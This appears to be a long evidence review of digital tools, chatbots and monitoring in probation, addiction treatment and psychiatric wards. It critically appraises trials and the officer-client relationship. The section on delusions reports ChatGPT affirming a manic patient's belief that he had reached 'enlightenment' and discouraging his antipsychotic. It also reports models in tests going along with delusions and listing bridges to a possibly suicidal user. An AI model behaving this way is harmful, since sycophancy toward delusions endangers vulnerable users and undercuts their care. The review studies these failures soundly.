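Participants in Shanghai had much more to lose. In China, authorities can order people who use drugs into community-based rehabilitation for up to three years. They sign an agreement, visit a social worker, take regular urine tests and must report in writing before leaving the city. After a positive test, authorities can send them to a closed compulsory treatment center for two years.

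Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of a Community-Based Addiction Rehabilitation Electronic System*, tested an app called CAREs with 40 people in this program, most of whom used methamphetamine. All 40 had ordinary rehabilitation, and 20 of them also had the app for six months. The app offered weekly lessons based on cognitive behavioral therapy, relaxation exercises, and questionnaires about craving, mood and drinking. The social worker could see each person's answers, urine results and location on a web page. The system raised an alarm if someone left Shanghai without notice.

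In the app group, 3.3% of urine samples were positive for drugs, compared with 7.5% in the other group, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly on any other outcome, including the longest period of abstinence, the severity of addiction and the amount of contact with social workers.

The urine result probably reflects how often people turned up to be tested more than whether they used drugs, though. Xu and colleagues counted every missed or refused test as positive, which is common in addiction trials. Forty people tested weekly for 26 weeks should have given 1,040 samples, but the team collected 987, so 53 were missing. The two groups together had 56 "positive" results. If the team applied its rule throughout, only about three samples contained drugs.

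Attendance may have been better for mundane reasons. The web page let social workers send a reminder to anyone who missed a test, and seven of the 20 did so. Police also caught two people in the comparison group using drugs, in weeks 20 and 25, and their missed tests after that would have counted as positive. Nobody in the app group was arrested, which slightly favors the app, but two arrests are too few to mean much. Because two years of detention were at stake, both groups had a strong reason to avoid a positive test, so even a good app might have made little difference.

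The trial also departed from its published plan. *A Community-Based Addiction Rehabilitation Electronic System to Improve Treatment Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) described recruiting 70 people, testing their urine twice a week and using the results as the main outcome. The pandemic ended the study at 40 people. In the final report, the tests were weekly and the main outcome was whether people used the system.

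Everyone in the app group completed the questionnaires at least once, and between seven and all 20 logged in each week. But they had to log in at least once a week, so the logins are weak evidence of whether they found the app useful. Their use of the optional features is better evidence. They used the relaxation exercises and the button for calling family less after the early weeks. They left messages for their social workers at first, but got few replies and were writing much less by the seventh week. The social workers showed more interest in location tracking, which 16 of the 20 used.

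The study plan allowed participants to leave the study at any time and for any reason, and all 20 people in the app group stayed to the end. It's hard to infer from this that they liked the treatment, as one might in an ordinary clinic, because they could not leave rehabilitation and the study excluded anyone who refused to use a smartphone app. Some participants switched off location tracking because of privacy concerns, an option that a court-ordered app might not offer.

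### An app and a mentor after jail

A randomized trial in Los Angeles combined an app called GeoPass with a peer mentor who had similar life experience. The participants were gay, bisexual or transgender people with drug or alcohol problems who had left jail and were at risk of HIV. The trial used contingency management to reward attendance rather than drug-free tests. Participants could earn $12 for engaging in addiction treatment and $18 for meeting the mentor or using services such as a health check or job training, up to $600. They recorded each appointment in the app and filled in a survey, and the mentor confirmed the visit.

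*Mobile enhanced prevention support for people leaving jail* (Edwards, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 19 program participants, about half of them on probation or parole, and three mentors. The interviews give a good picture of which parts of the program people cared about, but they can't show whether it worked. People who agree to an interview have also probably had a better experience than most.

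People mentioned money most often. One man said he couldn't afford shoes without the program. Many people entered appointments in the app only after attending them, to claim the payment, though the designers had meant it for planning ahead. Some used it less once they had earned all they could. Others said the payments came to matter less to them, and that they liked having a record of what they had done and knowing somebody else had seen it.

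The app had a large database of services, but participants mostly went where the mentor suggested. Several wanted to keep seeing their mentor after the payments stopped, and some were hesitant to use the app without one. Edwards and colleagues conclude that the mentor was the part most likely to last. The mentor could release an $18 payment by confirming a clinic visit, but was not a probation officer and could not send anyone back to jail. An officer with the same app would probably not have the same effect.

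### What the PARCA trial could detect

Faye Taxman, one of the researchers behind MAPIT, is also running the randomized trial of PARCA. The trial has a target enrollment of 50 people and should finish in May 2027.

This is a very small trial. Suppose half the participants get the app, nobody drops out, and 10% of the comparison group reach some goal, such as starting treatment. For the trial to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, about 43% of the app group would have to reach that goal. If 40% of the comparison group reached it, 78% of the app group would have to. The trial would have less than a 20% chance of detecting an effect like MAPIT's, which was an increase from roughly one person in ten to one in five.

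Agencies would therefore learn almost nothing from a null result in 2027, and a positive one would probably exaggerate the benefit, because only a very large difference would be statistically significant in a trial this small. The trial could still show whether people keep using the app and whether a larger study is practical. It would be a mistake for an agency to treat the trial as the test of whether PARCA works, particularly because it will measure the app under study conditions, with people willing to use it.

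### Chatbots

There is less evidence for programs that can hold a conversation. The best trial tested Woebot, a chatbot that led users through cognitive behavioral exercises with largely prewritten replies until its maker shut it down in 2025. Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Therapeutic Relational Agent for Reducing Substance Misuse*, recruited 180 American adults who had problems with alcohol or drugs. Half used Woebot for eight weeks while the others joined a waiting list. The Woebot group reduced its drinking or drug use by about nine occasions a month, and the waiting group by about three. Comparison with a waiting list can make a treatment look more effective, since people on the list get nothing and may put off changing until their turn comes. The participants were also volunteers who could delete the app without telling anyone.

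Suzy is a newer chatbot for people in addiction treatment, meant to help between clinic visits and calls with a recovery coach. Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues tested a scripted version with eight patients in 2022 (*Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*, 2026). In a one-hour video session, each patient tried 12 tasks, such as finding a local support group. The patients, two of whom had already advised on the design, gave Suzy an average usability score of 93 out of 100.

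A score like this is weak evidence of benefit. PARCA's testers rated that app just as highly, yet some never used it again. Suzy's testers had no chance to lose interest because a researcher was with them throughout. Comulada and colleagues state that they did not measure any effect on drug use.

The team then rebuilt Suzy on a language model with advice from recovery coaches and other experts, and tested this version only among themselves. It needed stronger safety rules than the scripted version. A patient might ask about withdrawal or the right dose of buprenorphine, and a plausible wrong answer could be dangerous, so the chatbot has to direct these patients to medical help. The researchers also ask how it should respond when someone asks about getting drugs or hiding their use. If that person is on probation, their message could be used as evidence.

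Patients liked that Suzy was available at any hour and did not judge them, but they wanted it to add to human support rather than replace it. Many people who tested early versions of PARCA also wanted it to supplement human support. Results from trials of scripted programs may not hold for language models. A language model can respond to what a person says, which might make it a much better coach, but it can also give advice that no clinician has checked.

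### The British government's "good evidence"

The Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026) says there is "good evidence" that platforms, chatbots and apps add value when they support, rather than replace, the relationship between probation staff and the people they supervise. It refers to tools that encourage people to take responsibility for themselves or help them tackle addiction. This is a surprisingly confident claim against the background described above. The document came out in October 2026 but records an expert roundtable held two years earlier, and it is not government policy.

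It cites four works for this claim. One appears to be CJTTEC's guide to chatbots in criminal justice, an introduction to the technology rather than a study of its effects. The guide's probation example is the Louisiana text-message program, and it gives no figures on whether the program helped anyone.

In *Digital justice*, Taylor, Van Rooy and Bartels (2023) review apps and text reminders for people on bail, probation and parole. They say they did the review because there is little systematic research on whether such apps work.

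The third study measured outcomes, and its results are fairly encouraging, but it was not about chatbots, addiction treatment or probation. McDougall, Pearson and Torgerson (2017), in *The effect of digital technology on prisoner behavior and reoffending*, looked at 13 British prisons that had installed self-service technology for prisoners over seven years. Disciplinary offenses fell, and reoffending in the first year after release went down by 5.36%, compared with 0.78% in similar prisons without the technology. Prisoners said they felt more in control of their lives. The prisons were not chosen at random, so those that installed the systems early may have been improving in other ways too. If self-service helped, it may have been because prisoners could do more for themselves without asking staff, which is almost the opposite of supporting a relationship with an officer.

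The last citation is probably to the review by Ross and colleagues, which found 171 publications on digital services in corrections. Only 33 were designed to evaluate a tool or measure its effects, and nine of those were about drugs or alcohol. The review gives the claim some support, because it identifies addiction as the one area with several comparable studies. But it also found relatively few evaluations overall, and it cites an earlier review of digital health programs for people in the justice system that found no studies of reoffending or other long-term justice outcomes.

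"Good evidence" is too strong for this. The summary of the Government Office for Science document more accurately cites "limited UK and international examples" suggesting that technology could do more to strengthen these relationships.

The idea is plausible. GeoPass users relied on their mentors, and people in Shanghai stopped writing when their social workers didn't answer. To test it, researchers would have to give people on probation the same app with and without an officer who takes part, and none of these trials did that. They would also need to know what kind of involvement helps. People using the app are unlikely to respond in the same way to a mentor who finds a clinic nearby and an officer who reads about their cravings that week.

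## What has been tested in psychiatric care?

Researchers have tested chatbots mostly on volunteers with depression or anxiety who live at home. Psychiatric services also monitor patients with much more serious illness, many of them detained, and some English wards have cameras in these patients' bedrooms. Researchers have hardly tested chatbots on people under such close supervision.

### Terabot on a ward in Warsaw

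The trial closest to this use took place in a psychiatric hospital in Warsaw. In *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia*, Stefaniak, Gabor-Siatkowska and colleagues (2026) tested a Polish-speaking program called Terabot with 35 inpatients, who had been hospitalized about six times on average.

The patient faced a screen showing a looped film of a man in a blue shirt and a hygiene mask. Terabot asked whether the patient agreed to do an exercise, named an emotion (anger, anxiety or shame) and asked about a time when the patient had felt it. If nothing came to mind, it offered an example, such as coming home hungry and realizing you forgot to go shopping. It then explained what the emotion does to the body, led a short relaxation exercise and set homework. Each session took 20 to 30 minutes, and the program was meant to last five days. The software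 used machine learning to interpret what patients said, but its replies followed a script.

Terabot's designers wanted a tool that patients could use alone at any time, to take some work off the staff. In the study, though, a facilitator sat in the room for every session. The facilitators had no clinical experience and gave no therapy. They asked patients to speak up, explained the tasks, wrote down signs of distress and could alert the patient's psychiatrist. Some patients turned to them for reassurance. The study therefore shows little about how patients would manage if they used Terabot alone.

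Patients rated Terabot on a five-point scale where 3 meant "hard to say." They gave it 4.25 for being understandable and 3.69 for helpful exercises, but only 3.0 for understanding their emotions and 2.97 for being enjoyable to talk to. The facilitators saw it freeze, misunderstand long answers and move on without acknowledging what a patient had just said. Psychiatric symptoms fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. The study had no control group, and the ward already offered group therapy, exercise and cognitive training, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to a few short sessions with Terabot.

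The ward treats people who are stable and at least partly in remission. Stefaniak and colleagues also excluded anyone who was in an acute psychotic crisis, had taken sedatives in the past week or had an active addiction. Some patients became frustrated or raised their voices. The researchers saw no lasting deterioration, but they had no systematic way of recording adverse events.

One of the study's leaders worked on the ward, which may have made some patients reluctant to criticize Terabot. One patient found it hard to be honest with a machine because "you don't know where it will go." In *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, Lee, Wright and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 people with anxiety who were living at home in Massachusetts, and some raised the same worry. One wondered, "who is monitoring this?" Inpatients have more reason to ask because ward staff have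 power over their discharge.

### Therabot and the waiting list

Therabot, which is unrelated to Terabot, runs on a language model that researchers at Dartmouth College trained further on therapy dialogues. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. The researchers gave 106 participants the chatbot and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

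After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. These figures come from *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, The Mental Elf's critique of the trial. Researchers often consider a five-point fall meaningful to patients, and the average Therabot user improved by more than that. But the waiting-list group improved too, so the chatbot itself probably added at most about 3.5 points.

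After four weeks, the groups differed by 0.84 standard deviations in anxiety and 0.82 in weight concerns. After eight weeks, the differences were 0.79 and 0.63. Effect sizes above 0.8 are usually considered large.

These results are impressive, but as in the Woebot trial in addiction, the comparison group was on a waiting list, which is easy to outperform. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. The Mental Elf adds that about 27% were receiving other treatment at the time, and that the participants were unusually well educated.

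Staff also watched Therabot more closely than they could watch most commercial apps. They read its replies after it had sent them, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages in all, an average of 260 each, so serious problems were rare. But finding them required staff to read every reply, which a hospital that bought a chatbot to save staff time might not do.

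According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, the researchers excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. That would rule out a large share of patients on an acute ward.

### Wysa in the National Health Service

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports a London trial that offered a chatbot app called Wysa to people waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service (NHS). Wysa uses AI to interpret messages and draws its exercises and videos from a prepared library.

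The team wanted 480 participants but randomized only 76 of the 2,161 people it screened, and 46 of those completed the follow-up. Over 12 weeks, depression scores fell by 2.62 points with the Wysa app and 2.59 without it. Anxiety fell slightly more in the group without the app. One of the researchers was affiliated with Wysa, which makes a bias against the app less likely.

This is weak evidence that Wysa doesn't work, though. The confidence interval for depression extends about three points in each direction, so it includes the two-point benefit the trial was designed to detect. Both groups also averaged nearly six sessions of ordinary therapy during the trial. Wysa may have added little once therapy had started, and the result is less informative about people who are still waiting with no help.

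The app sent data straight into each patient's health record and could generate automatic safety alerts, whereas most mental health chatbots in trials report only to researchers. Wysa's users were outpatients with mild or moderate symptoms, and the four the team interviewed mostly trusted the app because it came from the NHS. Patients detained by the NHS might trust it less for that reason.

### What the pooled trials add

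*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomized trials of chatbots that generate at least some of their own replies. On average, the chatbots reduced problems such as depression and anxiety by 0.30 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.004 to 0.59). Effects varied so widely that the prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new setting might fall, ran from −0.85, a substantial harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit.

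The reviewers rated none of the 14 trials as having a low risk of bias. They give a total of 6,314 participants, but the sample sizes they list add up to about 2,400, so the larger figure probably counts many people more than once. Several trials also have little to do with psychiatry, such as those that measured anxiety about speaking English or about an operation.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found a modest benefit for depression across ten studies and practically none for anxiety across eight. Therabot's large effect on anxiety therefore looks more like an exception than a typical result.

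Comparisons with human therapists are scarce. The review *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 104 women who had anxiety disorders and lived in conflict zones. Both groups improved, but those who saw a psychologist improved more than those who used a chatbot called Friend every day. The psychologists gave three hours of therapy a week, far more than most public services could offer. A smaller trial in the same review may be more useful to a service with a long waiting list. In that trial, 93% of the people who used a chatbot entered treatment within three months, compared with 70% of those who didn't.

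### No known trial with involuntary patients

None of these trials reports enrolling anyone whom a hospital was holding or treating against their will. Stefaniak and colleagues do not give the legal status of their 35 inpatients, but all of them were free to decline to take part.

The gap is partly deliberate, because ethics rules limit research on people who may be unable to give valid consent, in order to protect them. *Capacity to give informed consent in patients with severe mental disorder* (2026) explains that such limits have left forensic psychiatry, which treats mentally ill offenders, relying heavily on case reports and retrospective studies. *Exploring the Frontiers of Technology in Forensic Psychiatric Youth Care* points out that these patients may also find it hard to refuse a technology because they depend on their therapists.

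These protections are reasonable, but they restrict research more than purchasing, so a hospital could give detained patients a chatbot that nobody has tested on detained patients. The hospital would be extrapolating from studies of people who were less ill and could stop using the chatbot whenever they liked.

### When a chatbot agrees with a delusion

That extrapolation is riskiest for people with psychosis. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly whatever the evidence. Therapists generally try not to endorse it or argue with it. They ask how the person came to believe it and whether anything else could explain the same events. Language models tend toward sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), partly because developers train them on human ratings and people like replies that agree with them. Reflecting a man's words back to him is a good counseling habit that may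 help if he has said he wants to drink less, but it can backfire if he has said that his neighbors are sending him messages.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an English emergency department after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He had also been having long conversations with ChatGPT, then running on the model GPT-4o, and later gave his doctors a transcript.

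A patient asked ChatGPT whether he had "completed life," and it replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment." When he asked why he was in the hospital, it described an "inner awakening" that outsiders could mistake for mania. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice, and clinicians detained him under the Mental Health Act. ChatGPT also gave him some sensible advice, telling him to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan.

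Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness, and they cannot tell whether or how much the chatbot contributed. The chatbot's influence on his treatment seems clearer, since he cited the chatbot as a reason for refusing olanzapine, though people in a manic episode often refuse medication without such influence.

The ward responded by writing "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. His doctors justified limiting his right to receive information on the grounds that he lacked the capacity to make decisions about chatbot use, and they kept the restriction under review. He recovered over several weeks and agreed to keep the restriction after he left. This is an unusual case of an institution controlling someone's behavior by taking a companion away. The decision was probably right, but a ward that can ban a harmful chatbot could also ban one that comforts a patient or helps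 the patient question the staff.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes another case, a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who had improved little after six weeks of medication. He was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have been sustaining his beliefs, but withdrawal from other people is also a symptom of psychosis, so the illness could equally have led him to the chatbot.

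Cases like these cannot show how common the problem is. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT.

### Tests of how models respond

Researchers can test the replies more directly by sending chatbots messages that a patient might write. Moore, Grabb and colleagues at Stanford did this in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025). In one message, the user claimed to be dead and was puzzled that everyone was acting normally. A good reply would gently avoid confirming this belief, but some chatbots went along with it. In another, a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York, and some chatbots listed bridges without addressing the possible suicide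 risk.

In a Stanford study, human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while general-purpose models such as GPT-4o replied inappropriately to the same messages at least a fifth of the time. Chatbots sold or presented as therapists did worse than the general models. The models also expressed more stigma toward people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than toward people with depression, which is a bad sign for their use in psychiatric wards and addiction programs.

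Most of these tests involved short exchanges, whereas the man in the English case had talked to ChatGPT for days. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, came closer to his situation by running eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which a delusion developed over 12 turns. The models went along with the delusion more often than they challenged it, and they suggested help or another safety measure in only about a third of the turns that called for one. The models differed considerably, as the English patient also noticed when he later gave the same prompt to a different model and it suggested that he speak to a doctor.

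In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, 20 young doctors and psychologists found a similar weakness when they role-played patients in a crisis. They rated ChatGPT highly overall but judged its replies less appropriate when they acted out psychosis.

Developers have since tried to fix the problem. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 39% compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians. That still leaves more than half of them. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a July 2026 review, reports that frontier models still show substantial gaps in consistency and safety on psychiatric tasks, especially over several turns of conversation. The benchmark it cites covers psychiatric work in general, so it doesn't show how often the newest models endorse a delusion. A hospital would need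 to test that on the exact model and system prompt it planned to use, and again after each update.

Scripted programs largely avoid this danger. Terabot could not have told a patient that he was a prophet, because its script contained no such line. But patients complained about its repetitive replies and lack of follow-up questions, which a language model could easily improve. Whoever builds the next version will have to decide how far to move away from a fixed script.

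Chatbots may be useful alongside a human therapist. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the Therabot trial, imagines a patient leaving a session with an assignment and a chatbot to guide them through it. The therapist would still see the patient regularly and could notice if the conversations with the chatbot were going wrong.

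### Cameras in patients' bedrooms

Staff on a psychiatric ward have to check on patients through the night, sometimes every 15 minutes. They open a door or look through a panel, often with a flashlight, to make sure each patient is breathing. This wakes patients who badly need sleep, and they can still come to harm between checks.

Oxevision, from the British company Oxehealth, is purely a monitoring system, meant to help staff check on patients in their bedrooms. It uses an infrared-sensitive camera in a sealed unit on the wall. When the patient is still, software estimates pulse and breathing rates from slight movements and changes in skin color. A nurse who takes a reading sees about 15 seconds of clear video to confirm who is there and that they are all right. The system can also alert staff if, for example, someone has spent a long time in the bathroom.

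There is little evidence for the clinicians' claim that the camera lets patients sleep and detects emergencies sooner. In *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives in inpatient and acute mental health settings*, Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024) found 32 studies of ward surveillance, nine of them on systems of this kind, and rated half of the 32 as low quality. Results on self-harm, violence and cost were weak or inconsistent, and more than a quarter of the studies declared a conflict of interest. Supporters can fairly explain the lack of evidence by pointing out that serious harm on a ward is rare, so a study would have to be very large to show that cameras prevent it.

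Patients have objected most strongly to having the camera in the bedroom, which is often the only private place on a ward and is where they undress. A camera on the wall could frighten someone who has survived sexual abuse or who already believes they are under surveillance. The usual reply is that nobody watches continuously and that staff see clear images only briefly, but patients cannot tell whether anyone is watching, so the reassurance depends on trusting the staff. Some patients do say that they feel safer with the system.

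Patients and campaigners also fear that the camera will replace human contact. A nurse who opens the door at night can notice that someone is crying and sit with them. Hospitals reply that the system supplements these checks and frees nurses for more useful conversations. Whether it does depends on staffing. Staff on a ward that is short of nurses will be tempted to rely on the screen, and an alert doesn't help if nobody goes to the room.

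The sharpest dispute has been about consent. Some NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, switched the system on for everyone and let patients ask to opt out. The patient-led campaign group Stop Oxevision argued that many people did not know what the device was or that they could object. Defenders of the opt-out approach worried that the patients at greatest risk would be the most likely to refuse.

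NHS England took a position closer to the patients' in its *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* (2025). It asks trusts to explain the technology, seek consent and decide for each patient individually, rather than using it routinely across a whole ward. It also expects them to choose the least restrictive option and keep the decision under review. If a patient lacks the capacity to decide, staff need a lawful reason specific to that patient. This answers the objection to blanket use, but a detained patient may still doubt that it is safe to refuse.

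### A pill that reports when someone swallows it

Psychiatrists often cannot tell whether a drug has failed or the patient has stopped taking it. Abilify MyCite, which the FDA approved in 2017, was meant to let them distinguish the two. It combines aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, with a sensor about the size of a grain of sand. Stomach fluid activates the sensor, which sends a signal to a patch on the patient's torso. The patch passes the record to a phone app, and the patient can choose to share it with a doctor or a few relatives and friends.

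The clinicians' case is reasonable. A doctor who wrongly concludes that a drug isn't working may raise the dose or switch the patient to a drug with worse side effects. An accurate record could also protect a patient whom staff wrongly suspect of skipping doses.

But when the FDA approved the system, it stated that nobody had shown that the system improved adherence. A later study by the manufacturer, Otsuka, found that adults with schizophrenia had fewer psychiatric hospital stays after they started using the system than before. Like the before-and-after studies of Breaking Free Online, it had no control group. The system can also miss a dose the patient took, which matters a good deal if someone treats the record as proof.

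Critics soon noted the irony of putting a transmitter in a drug for schizophrenia, since some people with the illness already fear that others are tracking them. The manufacturer answers that patients decide whether to use the system and can stop sharing data at any time. That is a good answer for a patient who asked for the pill, but a weaker one for someone on a community treatment order, whose clinician might read a sudden gap in the data as a warning sign.

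Hospitals can also use an older way to make sure a patient has received a dose, which is to have a nurse inject it. Many antipsychotics come as injections that last for weeks. An injection is more physically intrusive than a pill, and some patients hate it. But it sends no data between appointments, and the patient sees a nurse each time.

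## What happens when the helper also reports to the supervisor?

Suppose the man on probation types "I used last night" into his app. His drug counselor could use the admission to help him, but his probation officer might have to report him for it. If the app passes his messages to both, he has a good reason not to admit it.

Human officers and clinicians had this dual role long before any software did, and researchers have studied how people respond to it.

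### Officers who help and enforce

Studies of psychotherapy often measure the alliance between therapist and client, which includes their bond and their agreement on goals. Skeem (2007), in *Relationship influences for probationers with mental disorder*, argued that this omits an important part of mandated treatment, the helper's power over the client. Skeem tested a questionnaire on both roles with nine specialist probation officers and 90 people with mental disorders on their caseloads. Its items cover caring, fairness, trust and how the officer uses authority. Over the following year, people who had better relationships with their officers broke fewer rules and were less likely to have their probation revoked.

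In a talk to probation staff in California, *Firm, Fair & Caring Relationships = Foundation for Effective Probation Supervision*, Skeem (2024) described similar results from South Central Los Angeles. Researchers interviewed 112 people shortly after their release on parole and followed them for nine months. Those with poor relationships had more violation hearings and rearrests, even after the researchers allowed for personality and the risk of reoffending. That adjustment matters because people who are doing well are also easier to get along with.

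Skeem's "firm, fair and caring" officer still enforces the rules, but explains them clearly, listens when the client disagrees and gives reasons for decisions. Skeem also cites a study of intensive parole supervision in which officers who combined enforcement with help did better than those who leaned heavily toward one or the other. So the dual role can work, at least when a skilled person holds it.

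Candor is part of what makes such a relationship good. Observers using Skeem's scale give the top score for trust to a client who tells the officer everything, including rule violations. But an Australian study suggests that this candor may harm clients. For *Evaluation of the Practice Guide for Intervention (PGI)*, Chong, Cassidy and Howard (2024) asked probation and parole officers in New South Wales to rate their relationships with the people they supervised. Among the 489 people analyzed, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with 66% higher odds of breaching or losing parole within a year. The ratings did not help predict new convictions.

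Chong and colleagues suggest that people in trusting relationships may disclose things that get their parole revoked. This fits the results, since these people had more recorded rule violations but showed no sign of committing more crimes. But the finding was one unexpected result among several tests. The confidence interval runs from 18% to 140%, and trust ratings by outside observers predicted nothing. Only 189 of the 1,130 people under supervision filled in the questionnaire, and most gave their officer full marks. They had to enter the officer's name on the form, which may have discouraged criticism.

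In England and Wales, many people on probation fear recall, which means a return to prison without a new conviction. Nacro's *A Probation Service fit for the future* draws on interviews with 74 people the charity had supported while they were on probation. It concludes that the large increase in recalls has affected people's relationships with their officers. These are the views of one charity's clients, but a greater risk of prison probably affects what people tell an officer who can start a recall.

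Psychiatric patients face similar pressure. In *Leverage, the Treatment Relationship, and Treatment Participation*, a 2013 study of nearly 200 outpatients in San Francisco, 40% reported that someone had recently used housing, money or the threat of criminal justice to keep them in treatment. Patients who felt more coerced were more likely to say they took their medication as prescribed, but were less satisfied with their care. Coercion may well have improved adherence, but the study relied on patients' own reports, and coercion also gave them a reason to claim they had taken pills when they hadn't.

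### How far this carries over to software

A chatbot could copy some of what good officers do. It can stay polite at any hour, explain a rule as often as someone asks and ask for their side of a dispute. *The Impact of Procedural Justice on Non-Compliance* gives some reason to think this would help. Among 667 Americans on supervision, those whose officers treated them fairly three months after release were more likely to feel fairly treated at nine months, and feeling fairly treated was associated with less reoffending.

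People judge an officer's fairness partly by the officer's decisions. An officer who hears about a relapse can often choose whether to find a treatment place, add a drug test or report a violation. A chatbot that only forwards messages makes no such choice. It may respond warmly to someone under supervision and then send their words to an officer they have never trusted.

A chatbot can also seem trustworthy without having done anything for the user. Skeem treats trust as a good indicator of a strong relationship because an officer has to earn it, for example by responding reasonably to earlier bad news. A user may confide just as much in a friendly chatbot on the first evening, before he has any idea what the officer will do with the information.

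*Do relationships matter*, from New Zealand's corrections department, mentions the possibility that a good relationship with an officer reduces reoffending only because it lets the officer influence the client in other ways. None of these studies tested software in the officer's place, so they are better evidence for training officers than for automating the relationship.

### Do people tell a machine more?

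People sometimes tell a machine things they hide from a clinician. In interviews for *A Conditional Companion* (2026), one person with a mental health disorder said they deliberately withheld information from a therapist and felt freer with ChatGPT. Another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with a language model than with a doctor. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026) found that users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, rated it more helpful if shame or stigma had put them off therapy. But both studies looked at people who already used these programs, and people who disliked confiding in a machine would probably have stopped using them.

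Controlled comparisons are less consistent. Some find no significant difference in how deeply people open up to a chatbot and to a human, according to *Measuring the "Interaction Gap" in Drama Therapy with AI* (2026). The result may depend on whether the setting feels anonymous and what users expect.

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested whether believing that someone is watching makes a difference. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a health interview with an animated character on a screen. The character asked about topics such as sleep, nodded, and said it was sorry to hear bad news. The researchers told some participants that the character was fully automatic, and others that a person in another room could see and hear them and was operating it. Separately, they varied whether a person really was operating it.

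Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged, averaging 16.5 points compared with 18.6 for the others. They also made less effort to present themselves well. Whether a person was actually in control made no difference to either score. One participant who had heard about the observers complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

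The differences were fairly small, and the researchers excluded more than a third of the participants, including those who did not believe what they had been told. The study also measured how people felt about disclosing rather than what they disclosed. Still, it suggests that people are more candid with an app when they believe nobody is listening, whether or not that is true. An agency could therefore get the most revealing messages by letting its clients wrongly believe that their conversations are private.

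American soldiers returning from a deployment complete a health questionnaire that goes on their military record, and some fear they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms. A later paper, *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017), describes a study of 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had spent a year in Afghanistan. The soldiers answered questions about post-traumatic stress on the official form, on an anonymous version and in a conversation with an animated interviewer. They reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. In a second, larger sample, the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

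The interviewer may have done better than the anonymous form because it built rapport. But it also asked the questions in slightly different words, and only 24 soldiers remained in the analysis after technical failures. Lucas and colleagues cite stronger evidence, from an earlier study without a chatbot, that consequences affect what soldiers report. Soldiers who filled in the questionnaire anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as those who filled in the official version.

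The researchers had promised the soldiers that nobody would watch the interview and that the recordings would stay with the research team. A probation app that shares its data can't honestly make this promise. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), participants whose chatbot was presented as a stranger often said they felt able to open up because it did not keep or share what they told it.

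It is also unclear how long the advantage lasts. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which patients who repeatedly used an animated character gave increasingly flattering accounts of themselves, while those who used a text-based system became more candid. Supervision can last for years, so results from a single conversation may not apply.

### One message, three designs

What happens to "I used last night" depends mostly on who can read it.

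In a confidential app, nobody else sees the man's message. The chatbot can ask whether he is safe, what happened beforehand and whether he wants to call his counselor. His officer may still learn about the relapse from a drug test, but the man loses nothing by writing about it. But nobody comes if he is in danger, and an officer who might have found him a treatment place doesn't learn that he needs one, though the chatbot could help him plan how to tell the officer.

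Another design keeps messages private except in an emergency. If a man on probation writes "I used last night," that alone should probably not count as one. If he adds that he took far more than usual and can't stay awake, the app should get help. Someone has to define the exception in advance, and the app has to recognize an emergency in words nobody anticipated. If the alert goes to his probation officer, he might keep quiet about an overdose. An ambulance crew doesn't need to know that he is on probation.

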